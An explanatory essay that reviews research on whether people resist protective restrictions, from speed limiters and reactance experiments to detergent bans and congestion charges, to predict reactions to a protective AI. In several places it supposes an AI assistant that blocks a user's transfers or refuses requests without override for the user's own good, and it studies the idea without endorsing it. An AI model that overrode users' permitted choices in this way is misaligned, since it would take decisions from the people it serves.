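# Would people resist a protective AI that takes away their options, even when it helps them?

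## What a protective AI can take away, and what counts as resistance

A protective AI intervenes in people's choices to keep someone from harm. It may only give advice, make a bad choice harder, or take the choice away. Psychologists, economists and road-safety researchers have long studied how people respond when human authorities or simple machines do these things, but they know much less about how people respond to an AI.

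Speed limiters are a useful first case because they range from devices that advise the driver to ones that remove the option of speeding. On 1 July 2026, Virginia became the first US state to fully implement a programme in which judges order speed limiters for some drivers. WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders* describes a demonstration the day before, in which the driver pressed the accelerator all the way down. An alarm sounded, and the car stayed at 25 mph on one street and 45 mph on another.

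### From advice to a hard restriction

The industry calls this technology intelligent speed assistance, or ISA. Its weakest form shows the current speed limit on the dashboard or beeps when the driver exceeds it. These warnings are advice that the driver is free to ignore.

European law adds a default, a setting that holds unless the person changes it. Every new car sold in the European Union since July 2024 must have Intelligent Speed Assistance. The driver can switch it off only for the current journey, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*. The system is on again the next time the car starts.

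Carmakers choose among four kinds of feedback that intelligent speed assistance can give while it is on. The European Commission's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe* lists them as a sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back against the foot, and automatic control of the speed. The driver can override even automatic speed control by pressing the accelerator a little deeper, so it is a soft restriction, meaning a limit that the person can override on the spot.

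A hard restriction is a limit that the person cannot override. Virginia's speed limiter is close to a pure example. According to *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* (Hurd, 2026), it lets the driver go 5 mph over the limit for 30 seconds, for merging or emergencies, but only twice each time they start the car. The restriction is therefore soft for the first 5 mph over the limit, under those conditions, and hard beyond that.

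Nudges are at the lighter end of this scale. A nudge steers people by changing how choices are presented, while leaving every option open. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) defines it in nearly the same way, as something that changes behaviour without changing the range of choices objectively available. The beep and the default are both nudges. The stiff pedal is a borderline case, because the driver can still speed but doing so takes some effort.

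A small inconvenience of this kind can have a large effect. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a field experiment with 280 people on One Sec, an app that makes users wait briefly before another app opens and lets them cancel. Over six weeks, actual openings fell by 57%, though nobody lost access to anything. When a delay works this well, a hard restriction has to be justified by the harm that the delay fails to prevent.

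The distinction between mandates and bans is separate from the scale. A mandate requires an action, and a ban forbids one. An ordinary speed limit is a ban, but a driver willing to risk the fine can break it, which a hard restriction would make impossible. The European rule is a mandate on carmakers that places at most a soft restriction on drivers. A Virginia court order is a mandate on the driver, and the device it puts in the car imposes a hard restriction. We therefore learn little from people's opposition to "a mandate" unless we know what the mandate still let them do.

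An AI assistant that handles someone's payments could take the same steps. It could warn that a transfer looks like fraud. It could hold suspicious transfers for a day unless the user has turned that feature off, or ask the user to confirm before it sends the money. Or it could refuse to send the money and give the user no way to override it.

### Whom the restriction protects

Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. The payment assistant that blocks a fraudulent transfer is paternalistic, and so is One Sec when somebody else installs it on a person's phone. Virginia's speed limiter is mostly not paternalistic because, although it may well save the driver's life, its advocates argue for it on behalf of other people. One of them, a Maryland police lieutenant, lost his legs in 2023 when a 19-year-old driving at 162 mph hit him. New York's law, which has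 a similar aim, requires a limiter for drivers caught speeding in New York City 16 times within 12 months, according to *New York mandates ISA for "super-speeders"*, a notice from the car-safety organisation Global NCAP.

The usual objection to paternalism has less force when an AI protects children, because most adults accept that a child may not yet be fit to make certain choices. But a parent who wants to make those choices may resist, and so may an adult whom an age check has wrongly classified as a child.

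Studies often mix support for limits on oneself with support for limits on other people, which can mislead. *A Holistic Inquiry of Intelligent Speed-Assist Technology* (Ghanipoor Machiani, Baradaran and Jahangiri, 2025) cites earlier research in which drivers preferred mandatory intelligent speed assistance for offenders and professional drivers, and voluntary assistance for themselves. Broad support for limiters in a poll may therefore be mainly a wish to see other people limited, and does not show that people welcome protection from their own choices.

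Whether a protective AI should take away people's options is a moral question, separate from whether people would resist. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI designed to support human flourishing, treats as an open question when an AI may constrain or resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of that user's longer-term good. People could resist a defensible intervention or tolerate a wrong one, so evidence about resistance does not settle which interventions are right.

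### Five forms of resistance

Reactance is the unpleasant drive to restore a freedom that a person sees as threatened or removed. The psychologist Jack Brehm described it in 1966. It is a state of mind that may or may not lead to action.

Resistance is a broader term, and it covers at least five things that a researcher could measure:

1. Disliking the restriction. The person resents it or rates it badly, and may go on complying.
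2. Wanting the lost option more. The option gains appeal because it is gone.
3. Evading the restriction. Virginia's programme covers only about 100 drivers so far, and Hurd reports that one of them has already got into trouble for tampering with the device, an offence that can bring jail.
4. Leaving for another provider. Someone whose chatbot refuses a request can open a rival's chatbot. A driver under a Virginia court order has no such exit, because the device has to go into every car that the driver has permission to use.
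5. Political action to end the restriction. This includes voting, lobbying and organised protest, such as the #Keep4o campaign by users who wanted OpenAI to keep one of its models, the subject of *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026).

A study of one form does not establish another. The survey of 286 California drivers by Ghanipoor Machiani and colleagues has a good example. In it, 181 people felt that ISA intrudes on their driving freedom, and 155 supported making it mandatory in all new vehicles. Those numbers are too large to be separate groups: at least 50 people must have given both answers. They felt the intrusion and backed the rule anyway. (The question about the mandate concerned ISA in general, so some of them may have had a warning sound in mind.)

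The wording of the question matters too. *Survey Indicates Strong Support for Anti-Speeding Tech* (Ionescu, 2024) reports on a poll of more than 1,800 US drivers, about half of whom would not mind a stiffer pedal or an automatic limit on their speed. When the California researchers asked which type of system drivers preferred, only 6 chose the one that controls the speed without the driver's input. People may tolerate a restriction that few would choose. Similarly, Virginia offenders who can choose between a limiter and a licence that covers only their commute tend to take the limiter. This shows that they dislike it less than the alternative, but not how much they dislike it.

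Two speeding measures suggest that the firmness of a restriction only weakly predicts whether it becomes law. In 2024 the California legislature passed a bill requiring new cars to alert drivers who went more than 10 mph over the limit, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. The alert was only advice, the lightest step on the scale, while Virginia's much firmer device became law. The obvious difference is that California's bill would have applied to everyone who bought a new car, whereas Virginia's law applies to people convicted of driving over 100 mph. A governor's veto is poor evidence of what drivers felt, however.

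### Four views of what people would do

There are four competing views of how people would respond to a protective AI that removes options. The first is that people resist the loss itself, even when the reason is good and the authority is sound. The second is that resistance fades as people come to accept a restriction they see is settled. The third is that people resist illegitimate authority, but will accept even a hard restriction from someone who they believe has the right to impose it. The fourth is that people won't resist, because they give up their options too readily. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) presents a strong version of this last view, with a scenario in which people let a very capable AI relieve them of the fatigue of making decisions, including what to eat and whom to vote for.

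Each of these views can be true of some people or restrictions, but they lead to different predictions about the same car. If the first is right, a driver should resent the limiter whoever ordered it. If the second is right, complaints should be loudest while the law is still in doubt and die down once the device is installed. If the third is right, drivers should react differently to a limiter imposed by a judge than to an identical one imposed by a carmaker. The fourth is the hardest to test with a convicted driver, who never had the chance to give up control freely. Testing it requires a case in which people can keep their options and choose not to.

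### The experiment that is mostly missing

To test these predictions directly, an experiment would have an AI remove an option for the participant's own good, then measure what the participant feels and does about it. Very few experiments have done even the first step.

The nearest is a study by Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*. They recruited 1,600 people to play a game in which a wildfire spreads across a forest of 100 tiles. At each step the player picks one burning tile to put out. An AI trained on the game first gives every burning tile a score between 0 and 1, and the system then fades out the tiles that score too low, so that the player cannot select them. The best-scoring tile always stays. Any other tile a stays if

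q(a) + W ≥ q(best) − ε

where q is the AI's score, W is a small random boost, and ε sets how much freedom the player has. At ε = 1 every burning tile is available. At ε = 0 the player is left with little more than the AI's favourite.

This is a hard restriction, and it helped. With ε at its best value, around 0.1, players did about 30% better than players with a free choice and about 2% better than the AI playing alone. Higher scores were also in the players' interest, since the researchers doubled the pay of the top-scoring 10%.

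The researchers recorded only the state of the game, the player's moves and the rewards. They did not ask whether players minded the block, and the game gave players no way to get around it or switch to a different assistant. The good scores don't show that players were content either. When ε is small, the AI estimates that every tile it leaves available is nearly as good as the best one, so a resentful player who deliberately chose the worst of them would still score almost as well. The stakes were also low, since few people would be sorry to lose a tile in a fictional forest.

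Other recent studies have the opposite gap, because they measured people's reactions without taking any actual options away from them. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) measured reactance to a chatbot. Participants adopted an assigned intention, such as ordering a high-sodium meal against dietary advice, and the chatbot commented on it in one of three styles. The situations were hypothetical, and the chatbot blocked nothing. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), 54 people, most of them aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine, read short stories in which a robot obeyed or refused an unsafe command, and rated the robot for trust, blame and other qualities. An older and larger survey, *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions* (Sankaran, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), showed 328 people videos of someone else using AI applications and asked them, among other things, whether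 the system might frustrate that user. People who imagine a restriction may predict their own reaction badly, and a stranger's reaction seems even harder to predict.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) studies chatbots that decline requests, which is closer to losing an option. Participants reacted worse to every kind of refusal than to full help. Outright refusal drew the most negative reactions, including the least willingness to use the chatbot again, and partial help drew the least negative. These results are evidence about whether people dislike a restriction and, less directly, whether they would leave for another provider. The study does not test paternalism, because a refusal may protect other people from the user, and some of the requests came with malicious motives.

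The full experiment still seems to be missing from the work of 2025 and 2026, so the evidence on the four views has to come largely from laws, human authorities and simpler machines. Some of it should carry over to a protective AI, because people lose the option whoever removes it. But a speed limiter enforces a number that the driver can read on a sign, while an AI that judges each case separately may give the person no way of knowing in advance which choices it will take away. This difference is likely to matter throughout.

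## The view that people resist the loss itself

Suppose a payment assistant blocks a customer's transfer to a fraudster. If people resist the loss of an option in itself, the customer may resent the block even though it saved their money, because the assistant made a decision they regarded as their own. The psychological case for this view comes mainly from reactance theory. Economists have added experiments in which one person restricts another's choices and both have real money at stake.

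### How reactance arises

Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026) divide Brehm's theory into four steps in *Don't Tread on Me*, a handbook chapter on reactance research. In the first step, a person believes they are free to do something, which requires that they know about the option and feel able to take it. If an assistant hid investments its user had never heard of, the user would have fewer options but, on Brehm's theory, would feel no reactance.

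The second step is the elimination of the freedom, as with a hard restriction, or a threat that only limits it. Brehm defined threats broadly enough to include an attempt at persuasion. Even a favour can arouse reactance when the recipient feels pressed to return it, so a well-meaning helper can still provoke it.

The third step is reactance itself, which should be stronger when the freedom matters more, when the threat is more severe, and when the person loses a larger share of their freedoms. It should also be stronger when nothing else would meet the same need, as when someone takes a hungry person's only food. Experiments show that more severe threats produce more reactance. But Rosenberg and colleagues cite only one early study in favour of the prediction about the share of freedoms lost, and one against it, and they note that researchers have hardly tested the prediction about needs.

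In the last step, the person tries to restore the freedom. They may do the forbidden thing, which psychologists call a boomerang effect, or encourage others to do it. They may become hostile toward whoever imposed the restriction, and the lost option may become more attractive to them. If none of this works, they may stop feeling reactance and feel defeated instead. That state resembles learned helplessness, in which people accept that they cannot change their situation. An AI company could easily mistake it for consent, since people stop complaining in both cases.

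The theory supports this view in its strong form because none of the four steps depends on whether the restriction benefits the person. A benefit can still matter indirectly, by changing how important the freedom seems. But the customer probably sees the lost freedom as the freedom to decide where their own money goes, rather than the freedom to be defrauded, which hardly anyone values. According to later work on reactance cited in *Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025), people mostly defend their freedom to choose and care less about any specific thing they might have chosen. If so, showing the customer that the transfer was a bad one would do little to make the loss seem smaller.

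### Measuring it as anger joined with negative thoughts

Brehm believed that nobody could measure reactance directly, and for decades researchers inferred it from what people did or how much they wanted the lost option. In 2005, the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen measured it directly by having people read health messages, rate how angry they felt, and write down their thoughts. Coders then picked out the negative thoughts. Dillard and Shen compared four models, in which reactance consisted of negative thoughts alone, anger alone, both acting separately, or both intertwined in a single state. The intertwined model fitted best, and most later studies have used it.

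On this measure, someone who disagrees with a restriction shows reactance only if they are also annoyed. In theory, people perceive a threat to their freedom before they have either response. Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025), in *Pushing Reactance Theory*, tested this two-step process in an online experiment with 955 people and found that it explained the data better than the logical alternatives.

The measure may pick up anger about a bad outcome rather than about lost freedom. Someone whose AI assistant wrongly blocks a rent payment will be angry and think badly of the assistant, but perhaps only because the rent is late. Anger and negative thoughts count as evidence about lost freedom only if the researcher also asks whether the person felt their freedom was threatened. The measure may also work less well outside persuasion studies and student samples. Sittenthaler and colleagues built a different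 questionnaire, the Salzburg State Reactance Scale, partly because nobody had tested Dillard and Shen's measure there.

### Miami's ban on phosphate detergents

The best-known study of people losing a real option concerns laundry detergent. On 1 January 1972, Dade County in Florida, which includes Miami, banned the sale, possession and use of detergents containing phosphates because they polluted the water. The marketing researcher Michael Mazis and two colleagues first wrote about the ban in 1973. *Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory* (Mazis, 1975) gives a full account of interviews held seven to nine weeks after the ban began, with 76 women in Miami and 45 in Tampa, where phosphate detergents remained legal. All the women were white, had middle incomes and at least one child at home, and had mainly used phosphate detergents in the previous six months.

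The women rated their usual phosphate detergent on seven qualities, from 1 (poor) to 11 (absolutely perfect). Women in Miami gave higher ratings than women in Tampa on all seven, by about 0.6 points on average. For stain removal, the average was 8.00 in Miami and 6.96 in Tampa, but for gentleness the two cities' ratings were almost the same.

The higher ratings in Miami could have a simpler cause than reactance. As Mazis acknowledges, if the new detergents cleaned worse, the old ones would look better by comparison. He therefore put more weight on a comparison within Miami. One manufacturer had quickly reformulated all its brands without phosphates, so its customers could keep buying their usual brand, while customers of slower manufacturers had to switch. A woman's group depended on what her detergent's manufacturer did, not directly on how she felt about the ban.

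| Average rating in Miami, out of 11 | 44 women who had to switch brands | 23 women who kept their brand |
|---|---|---|
| Phosphate detergent (banned) | 8.6 | 8.7 |
| Phosphate-free detergent (the replacement) | 7.0 | 7.9 |

The women who had to switch did not think more highly of the banned detergent than the others did. They thought less of the replacement. About 71% of them also believed that it cost more to use, compared with 30% of those who kept their brand. Popular accounts tend to tell this differently. In Hidden Brain's *You're Not the Boss of Me!*, a podcast episode, Rosenberg describes the finding as Miami residents coming to like the banned product more. That fits the comparison with Tampa, but not the more careful comparison within Miami. (Ratings of the banned product were already high, which left little room for them to rise.)

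Both groups had lost phosphates, but only the women who had to switch had also lost a familiar brand. This makes it harder to predict resistance from the number of options an AI removes. People may feel a loss mainly when it disrupts something they recognise as theirs. Alternatively, the women who had to switch may simply have distrusted an unfamiliar brand, and would have done so without any ban.

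Mazis's figures imply moderate effects, about 0.44 standard deviations for the difference between the cities and 0.54 for the difference between the two groups in Miami. But the study had so few women that the true effects could be close to zero or twice as large. Mazis also had no ratings from before the ban, so the cities may have differed already.

Some households evaded the ban by smuggling in detergent from neighbouring counties or stockpiling it beforehand. Women in Miami were also less keen on legal restrictions on phosphates than women in Tampa, averaging 2.76 against 2.20 on a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 5 (strong disagreement). But the Miami average was still slightly on the side of agreement. These women disliked parts of the restriction but did not, on average, reject it, like the California drivers who backed a mandate for speed assistance even though they felt it intruded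 on their freedom.

### Control aversion

Economists have looked for resistance in how people behave when someone limits their choices. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, used a game with two players, a principal and an agent. The agent has 120 units of money and decides how many to give to the principal, who receives two units for each one given. Before the agent decides, the principal can either set a minimum gift (5, 10 or 20 units, depending on the version of the game) or leave the agent free to choose.

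Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum, even though a minimum should raise gifts by stopping the least generous agents from giving nothing. Agents gave an average of about 23 units when they were free to choose and 17.5 when the principal imposed a minimum of 10. Doing less of what someone wants because they enforce it is called control aversion. Most of the agents who reacted this way said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their autonomy.

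Later results are mixed. Other economists ran the game three more times, with 364 participants in all and minimums of 5 and 10. They mostly found small hidden costs, and their results largely conflicted with the original ones. Another team reproduced the effect in a version where the players could make informal agreements, but it vanished when the minimum applied to both players. Control aversion therefore seems real, but its size depends heavily on the setting.

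Resistance is also easier in the game than under protection, because an agent who responds to control by giving less keeps more money. Some agents may have used the principal's distrust as an excuse to be selfish. A customer who defies a fraud block, by contrast, is likely to lose the money. The agents' behaviour is therefore weak evidence about whether people would resist when resisting harms them, which is the case that matters for a protective AI.

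*Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* comes somewhat closer. Its experiment adds an investor to the game, and the principal controls the agent by limiting how far the agent can repay the investor's generosity. Control still has hidden costs, even though the principal and the agent gain from the same outcomes. These costs are lower when the principal sets a rule in advance for all agents than when the principal restricts a particular agent.

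If that result carries over to machines, a speed limiter that holds every driver to the posted limit should provoke less resistance than an assistant that examines one customer's transfer and refuses it. Most of the interest in protective AI, however, is in its ability to judge individual cases. That ability makes it useful but may also make its restrictions feel personal, though perhaps only if people think a machine can distrust them.

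### What people will pay to decide for themselves

In 2014, the economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz tried to measure how much people value the right to decide for its own sake, apart from the better results they usually expect from having control. Participants had the right to choose a project and how much effort to put into it, but they could hand that right to another player. They stated the minimum effort they would require from the other player to do so.

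At that point, a participant should be indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it up. Each option is a lottery with known odds and payoffs. Later in the experiment, the economists presented the same lotteries with no decision right attached and asked participants how much each was worth to them. Someone who cared only about the results would value the two equally. Most participants valued the lottery from handing over the decision more highly, by about 17% on average. They had therefore required better prospects to give up control, and the difference is how much they were willing to sacrifice to keep it.

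This is probably the clearest evidence that people value deciding for its own sake, because it does not depend on anger, distrust or an unfamiliar brand. But it supports only a moderate version of the view. If people place a limited value on the right to decide, a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Someone who would give up a sixth of their winnings to stay in control might still be glad of an AI that saves them from losing everything. The participants also chose to give up control, and people might want more compensation if an AI took it from them.

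### Why a lost option might become more attractive

Brehm's theory predicts that people will want a removed option more, but it does not explain in much detail how this happens. Schumpe and Leander borrow an explanation from goal systems theory, which treats the mind as a network of goals and the means to reach them. The more strongly a person associates a means with a goal, the more useful that means seems. The theory assumes that each means has a limited amount of association to divide among its goals, so an activity that serves two goals is linked more weakly to each than if it served only one.

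On this theory, when something serves one goal but harms another, the harm makes it seem a better way to reach the goal it serves. The worse ice cream seems for a diet, the more it seems like a way to enjoy oneself. A prohibition can create the same conflict. When a teenager wants to obey her parents but also have fun at a party, learning that drugs are against the rules makes them seem a better way to have fun.

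This account requires the person to care about the goal that the forbidden option harms. A teenager with no wish to obey her parents has no conflict, so their rule against drugs should not make drugs more appealing to her. Yet one would expect reactance to be strongest in people who care least about obeying. Schumpe and Leander could reply that such people have other goals at stake, such as staying safe, but then the danger would make drugs appealing, and the prohibition might not matter.

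If this account is right, offering another way to reach the same goal should make the forbidden one less attractive. In an experiment that Schumpe and Leander describe, environmental activists watched a video of a violent protest group, and some of them also saw peaceful ways to campaign. Those who saw the alternatives thought the violent group less useful and were less inclined to join it. The researchers did not measure reactance, but Shen did in a 2015 study of messages about skin cancer. Readers who could choose between sunscreen and protective clothing showed less reactance than readers who were given only one option. A payment assistant that refuses a suspicious transfer might therefore do better to also offer a reversible way to pay.

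### Who reacts most strongly

People differ in how readily they feel restricted. Trait reactance is a person's lasting tendency to respond to influence and rules with reactance. The best-known measure is probably the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale, which has 14 statements about such things as enjoying contradicting others.

The trait can determine whether a restriction provokes reactance at all. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study in which a message describing COVID-19 vaccination as mandatory produced more reactance than one describing it as voluntary, but only among people high in trait reactance. Patients with depression or bipolar disorder who score high on the trait are less likely to keep taking their medication. That is worrying for a protective AI, because resisting harms the patients themselves. However, these patients were free to stop, so their behaviour is better evidence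 of how people respond to advice than to hard restrictions.

Psychologists disagree about how much the scales measure. Critics argue that the scales explain little and may mostly reflect how a person feels at the time. One recent analysis found that the statements in the Hong scale share a single factor, but this factor accounts for little of the variation in people's answers. A company would be unwise to use such a score to decide which customers can tolerate a restriction.

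The person's state of mind also matters. Rosenberg and Siegel found in 2021 that a controlling message aroused the most reactance in people who felt safe and certain beforehand. Among people who felt uncertain, it aroused no more than a supportive message did. If this applies to fraud, customers who already doubt a transfer would accept a block fairly easily. Customers whom the fraudster has fully convinced would resent the block most, even though they most need it.

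### Pushy messages and real removals

Most experiments on reactance vary the wording of a message without taking any options away. In the standard design, one group reads a message with words like "must" and "should", and another reads the same advice with "perhaps" and "maybe". The forceful wording reliably arouses more reactance, and it sometimes backfires. Bensley and Wu found in 1991 that students drank more after a forceful message against drinking than after a mild one, though all of them remained free to drink.

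Stephen Rains's 2013 meta-analysis, the main statistical summary of this research, combined 20 studies with 4,942 participants and supported Dillard and Shen's model. Those studies concerned persuasive messages, so any average effect drawn from them describes how people respond to pressure and cannot be used to estimate how they respond to losing an option.

Bilfinger, Brummernhenrich and Jucks had 623 people read an article about cutting the climate impact of transport. Some versions appealed to readers to change their own behaviour and others called for changes in policy. Readers felt that the personal appeals threatened their freedom more, although only a policy can remove options. Perhaps people react more to feeling that someone is telling them what to do than to losing options. An AI that lectured its users might then provoke more reactance than one that quietly blocked a few dangerous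 actions.

Bruns and Perino (2023), in *The role of autonomy and reactance for nudging*, compared a recommendation, a default and a mandate for contributions to climate protection. People found the default more threatening to their freedom than the recommendation, and the mandate more threatening still. This is the order one would expect if people resist the loss of options itself. The contributions benefited everyone, though, so the experiment does not show how people rank restrictions that protect only themselves.

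People may also expect to mind a restriction more than they do. In one set of experiments, participants who read an explanation of a default expected it to harm their autonomy, but those who faced the default reported no such harm, with or without an explanation. A default is only a nudge, so the result might well differ for a hard restriction, but it supports the concern that people predict their own reactions badly.

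Evidence about lasting reactions is scarcer. Most message experiments record a response soon after the message, and even the Miami interviews took place within about two months of the ban. Mazis listed how long reactance lasts as an open question. Five years after Miami's ban, *The rationale for a ban on detergent phosphate in the Great Lakes* (1977) reported that consumers had accepted such bans where governments adopted them. The paper argued for a policy that the US Environmental Protection Agency was promoting, so it is not neutral, but it suggests that resentment like Miami's did not become lasting opposition elsewhere.

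Changes in the drinking age are the usual counterexample. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Engs and Hanson in which students under 21 drank more after the legal age rose from 18 to 21. But students could break this ban, and many could still get alcohol easily, whereas people can't get around a hard restriction.

Brehm's later work on motivation gives a reason to expect less reactance in that case. He argued that people put the most energy into a goal when it is difficult but possible, and little into one they see as impossible. Schumpe and Leander explain that the drive to restore a freedom should therefore be weak when restoring it is either very easy or hopeless. They cite work by Laurin and colleagues in which people reacted more strongly just before a restriction took effect than afterwards. So drivers might resist a speed limiter more if they can sometimes defeat it than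 if they never can.

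## The view that resistance fades once a restriction is settled

Supporters of the view that resistance fades expect reactance to weaken once a freedom is gone for good. They also think people come to like a settled restriction more and the lost option less, which psychologists call rationalization. For example, a customer whose payment assistant will never again send money instantly to a stranger might decide that instant transfers weren't very useful anyway.

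Reactance and rationalization are opposite responses to the same loss, and both had been studied for decades when Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) tried to reconcile them in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*. They proposed that people rationalize absolute restrictions, meaning ones that are certain to take effect, and react against ones that somebody may still stop. Earlier studies fitted this idea. Research on rationalization had mostly concerned things that had already happened or definitely would, while participants in reactance experiments could usually get around the restriction. In a 1966 experiment by Brehm and others, people wanted a record more after learning that they could not have it as a gift, but they could still buy it in a shop.

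### Definite bans and doubtful ones

In the first of two experiments by Laurin and colleagues, 76 students read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing else. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third group read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. All the students then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the change would annoy them.

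Students who thought the law was definite viewed lower limits more favourably than those who had not read about a law, and students who thought it might fail viewed them less favourably. The first difference barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the second just missed it. Both were larger among students who drove often (standardised coefficients of 0.41 and −0.40) and absent among students who rarely drove. This makes sense if people respond only to their own losses.

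A simpler explanation, though, is that people may infer that everyone thinks a law is a good idea when they hear it is definite, and that it has critics when they hear it could fail. The second experiment tested this with 258 Americans. Half read about a ban in the United States on using a phone while driving, and half read about the same ban in India. Readers could draw the same inferences about either country, but only the American ban affected them.

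The pattern appeared only for the American ban. Compared with people who hadn't read about a ban, those who thought it was definite cared less about using a phone at the wheel, and those who thought it might fail cared more. Whether the chance of failure was "quite small" or "reasonable" made little difference, so even slight doubt may provoke reactance.

The result is also some evidence against the worry that people who stop complaining have just given up. Someone who is resigned to a loss still wants what they lost, whereas these participants wanted it less. But they had only read about a ban, and the eight groups were small, at about 32 people each.

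A harder problem is telling which restrictions are absolute. Laurin and colleagues require a restriction to be certain, complete and permanent, so a ban does not qualify if it exempts some people, is hard to enforce or could be repealed. Few real laws would meet this standard, so when people resist a law, a supporter of the theory can nearly always point out afterwards that it was not absolute. For example, women in Miami rated banned detergents highly at least seven weeks into the ban. This looks like evidence against rationalization, but a supporter could say that smuggling made the ban incomplete.

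### Before and after a policy starts

In *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025) avoid some of this difficulty by looking only at whether a policy has started. They combined survey data from 49,674 people with six preregistered experiments on 4,629 more, and concluded that reactance to mandates, bans and similar policies is temporary.

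The survey asked people in 26 European countries about smoking bans in 2005 and again in 2006, according to Faunalytics' *Getting Past The Growing Pains Of Systemic Policy Change*, a summary of the research. Belgium, Scotland and Spain all banned smoking in indoor workplaces between the two rounds. Average opposition fell by 17% in Scotland and 6% in Belgium, but did not fall significantly in Spain. The researchers suggest that debate continued in Spain because its ban was only partial. Laurin's theory would also predict this, although three countries are too few to show that the gaps in the ban explain the Spanish result. The Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025) reports that surveys on American seat belt laws and stricter Dutch speed limits showed the same decline in reactance.

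In the experiments, some participants read about a policy due to start in a year, and others read about the same policy as if it had started a year earlier. Both groups then rated their anger at the government from 1 to 6.

| Participants | Policy | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 719 in the UK | A tax on cars, alcohol or meat | Less anger at an existing tax, with the smallest difference for meat |
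| 244 in the UK | Compulsory vaccination | Less anger at an existing rule, whatever people thought of vaccines |
| 809 in Germany | A motorway speed limit | The same, but with a smaller difference |
| 600 in the UK | A ban on commuting by car | People thought less about personal losses if the ban already existed |
| 1,635 in the UK | The same ban | Writing about personal losses increased resistance |
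| 622 in the UK | The same ban | Reading about benefits to society reduced resistance |

The three experiments on commuting measured people's anger, their frustration, and how much they felt the ban restricted their freedom.

These experiments also support an explanation for the decline. Before a policy starts, people think mainly about what they will personally lose. Once it is in place, they think less about those losses and give more weight to what society gains. The best evidence comes from the experiments that prompted people to think about losses or gains, because they changed what people attended to instead of only asking about it.

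Resistance was 16% lower on average when the policy already existed. A drop of that size would lower a rating of 4 to about 3.4, so many people were probably still angry, though less so. The researchers call reactance "transient", which seems too strong for a decline this small.

Temporary anger can also do harm while it lasts. Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021), in *Vaccination policy reactance*, found that reactance to compulsory COVID-19 vaccination can make people less willing to get a flu vaccine or take other precautions against COVID-19. (Böhm worked on both papers, and by coincidence this one also has 4,629 participants in total.)

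### Stockholm's congestion charge

In January 2006, Stockholm began charging drivers to cross a boundary around its inner city. Drivers could still go wherever they liked if they paid, so the charge restricted them less than a ban would have, but it was still very unpopular. The mayor's party had promised voters there would be no such charge, then agreed to one because the Green party demanded it in return for supporting the national government. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compared six surveys that asked residents how they would vote in a referendum on the charge.

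| Survey | Stage | Would vote for the charge (excluding "don't know") |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Planned | 43% |
| 2005 | Just before the start | 34% |
| 2006 | Four months into a trial | 53% |
| 2007 | Permanent | 65% |
| 2010 | Permanent | 67% |
| 2011 | Permanent | 68% |

The charge cut traffic across the boundary by about 22%, but Eliasson shows that this accounts for only a small part of the rise in support. People's belief in the benefits rose slightly when the charge began and had fallen back to about its 2004 level by 2011, while support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Support also rose among drivers who paid often, from 15% to 53%.

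Many residents did not notice that they had changed their minds. In 2006, 29% of voters said they had become more positive that year, but when a 2007 survey asked about 2006, only 13% said so. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people weighed new evidence and revised their opinion.

However, the theory that certainty produces acceptance does not fit the timing well. Support for the charge rose by 19 points during a trial that was due to end within months, with a referendum still to come. By Laurin's definition, the charge was not absolute at that point, so it should have provoked reactance. Experience of the charge seems to have mattered more than certainty that it would last.

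Laurin's later paper, *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), supports this. In three field studies, people rationalized a change more in the days just after it took effect than in the days just before, although they already expected it. The first study, on San Francisco's ban on plastic water bottles, had only 29 people before the ban and 50 after, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*.

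The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* describes the other two studies, which were larger. In one, 248 smokers in Ontario reported how often they smoked in places where a new law would forbid it, and were later asked to recall how often they had. Those asked after the law took effect remembered smoking there less than they had first reported, as if they had not lost much, while those asked before it took effect gave the same figure both times. In the other, 621 Americans were more positive about Donald Trump's presidency in the week after his inauguration than in the week before, whether or not they had learned anything that changed their opinion of him.

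The growth in support for Stockholm's charge has possible explanations besides rationalization. Eliasson suggests that people may dislike any change, and so first opposed introducing the charge and later opposed removing it. He also points out that the referendum gave the charge democratic legitimacy, and that the parties which had opposed it then agreed to spend the revenue on a new road. Some of the later increase in support may therefore have come from people accepting the authority behind the charge, which they might not have done if the government had kept it without a vote.

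New York's more recent toll gives weaker support. In December 2024, a month before drivers began paying to enter part of Manhattan, 29% of voters across New York State supported the toll and 51% opposed it. By May 2025 the figures were 39% and 41%, according to Streetsblog NYC (2025). The improvement then stalled, with 37% wanting to keep the toll and 44% wanting to end it in a poll published on 1 July (Siena College, 2025). The comparison with December is also rough, because the December question was about the governor's plan to bring the toll back (NY1, 2025). By May the Trump administration was attacking the toll, so New Yorkers had good reason to think it might not last. That could be why the improvement stalled, but there are many other possible explanations.

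### Policies that people defeated

Researchers can compare opinion before and after a policy only if the policy takes effect, and can follow opinion for years only if the policy lasts. The policies that people hate most may never take effect, or may not last. If so, studies of the policies that last will overstate how much resistance fades.

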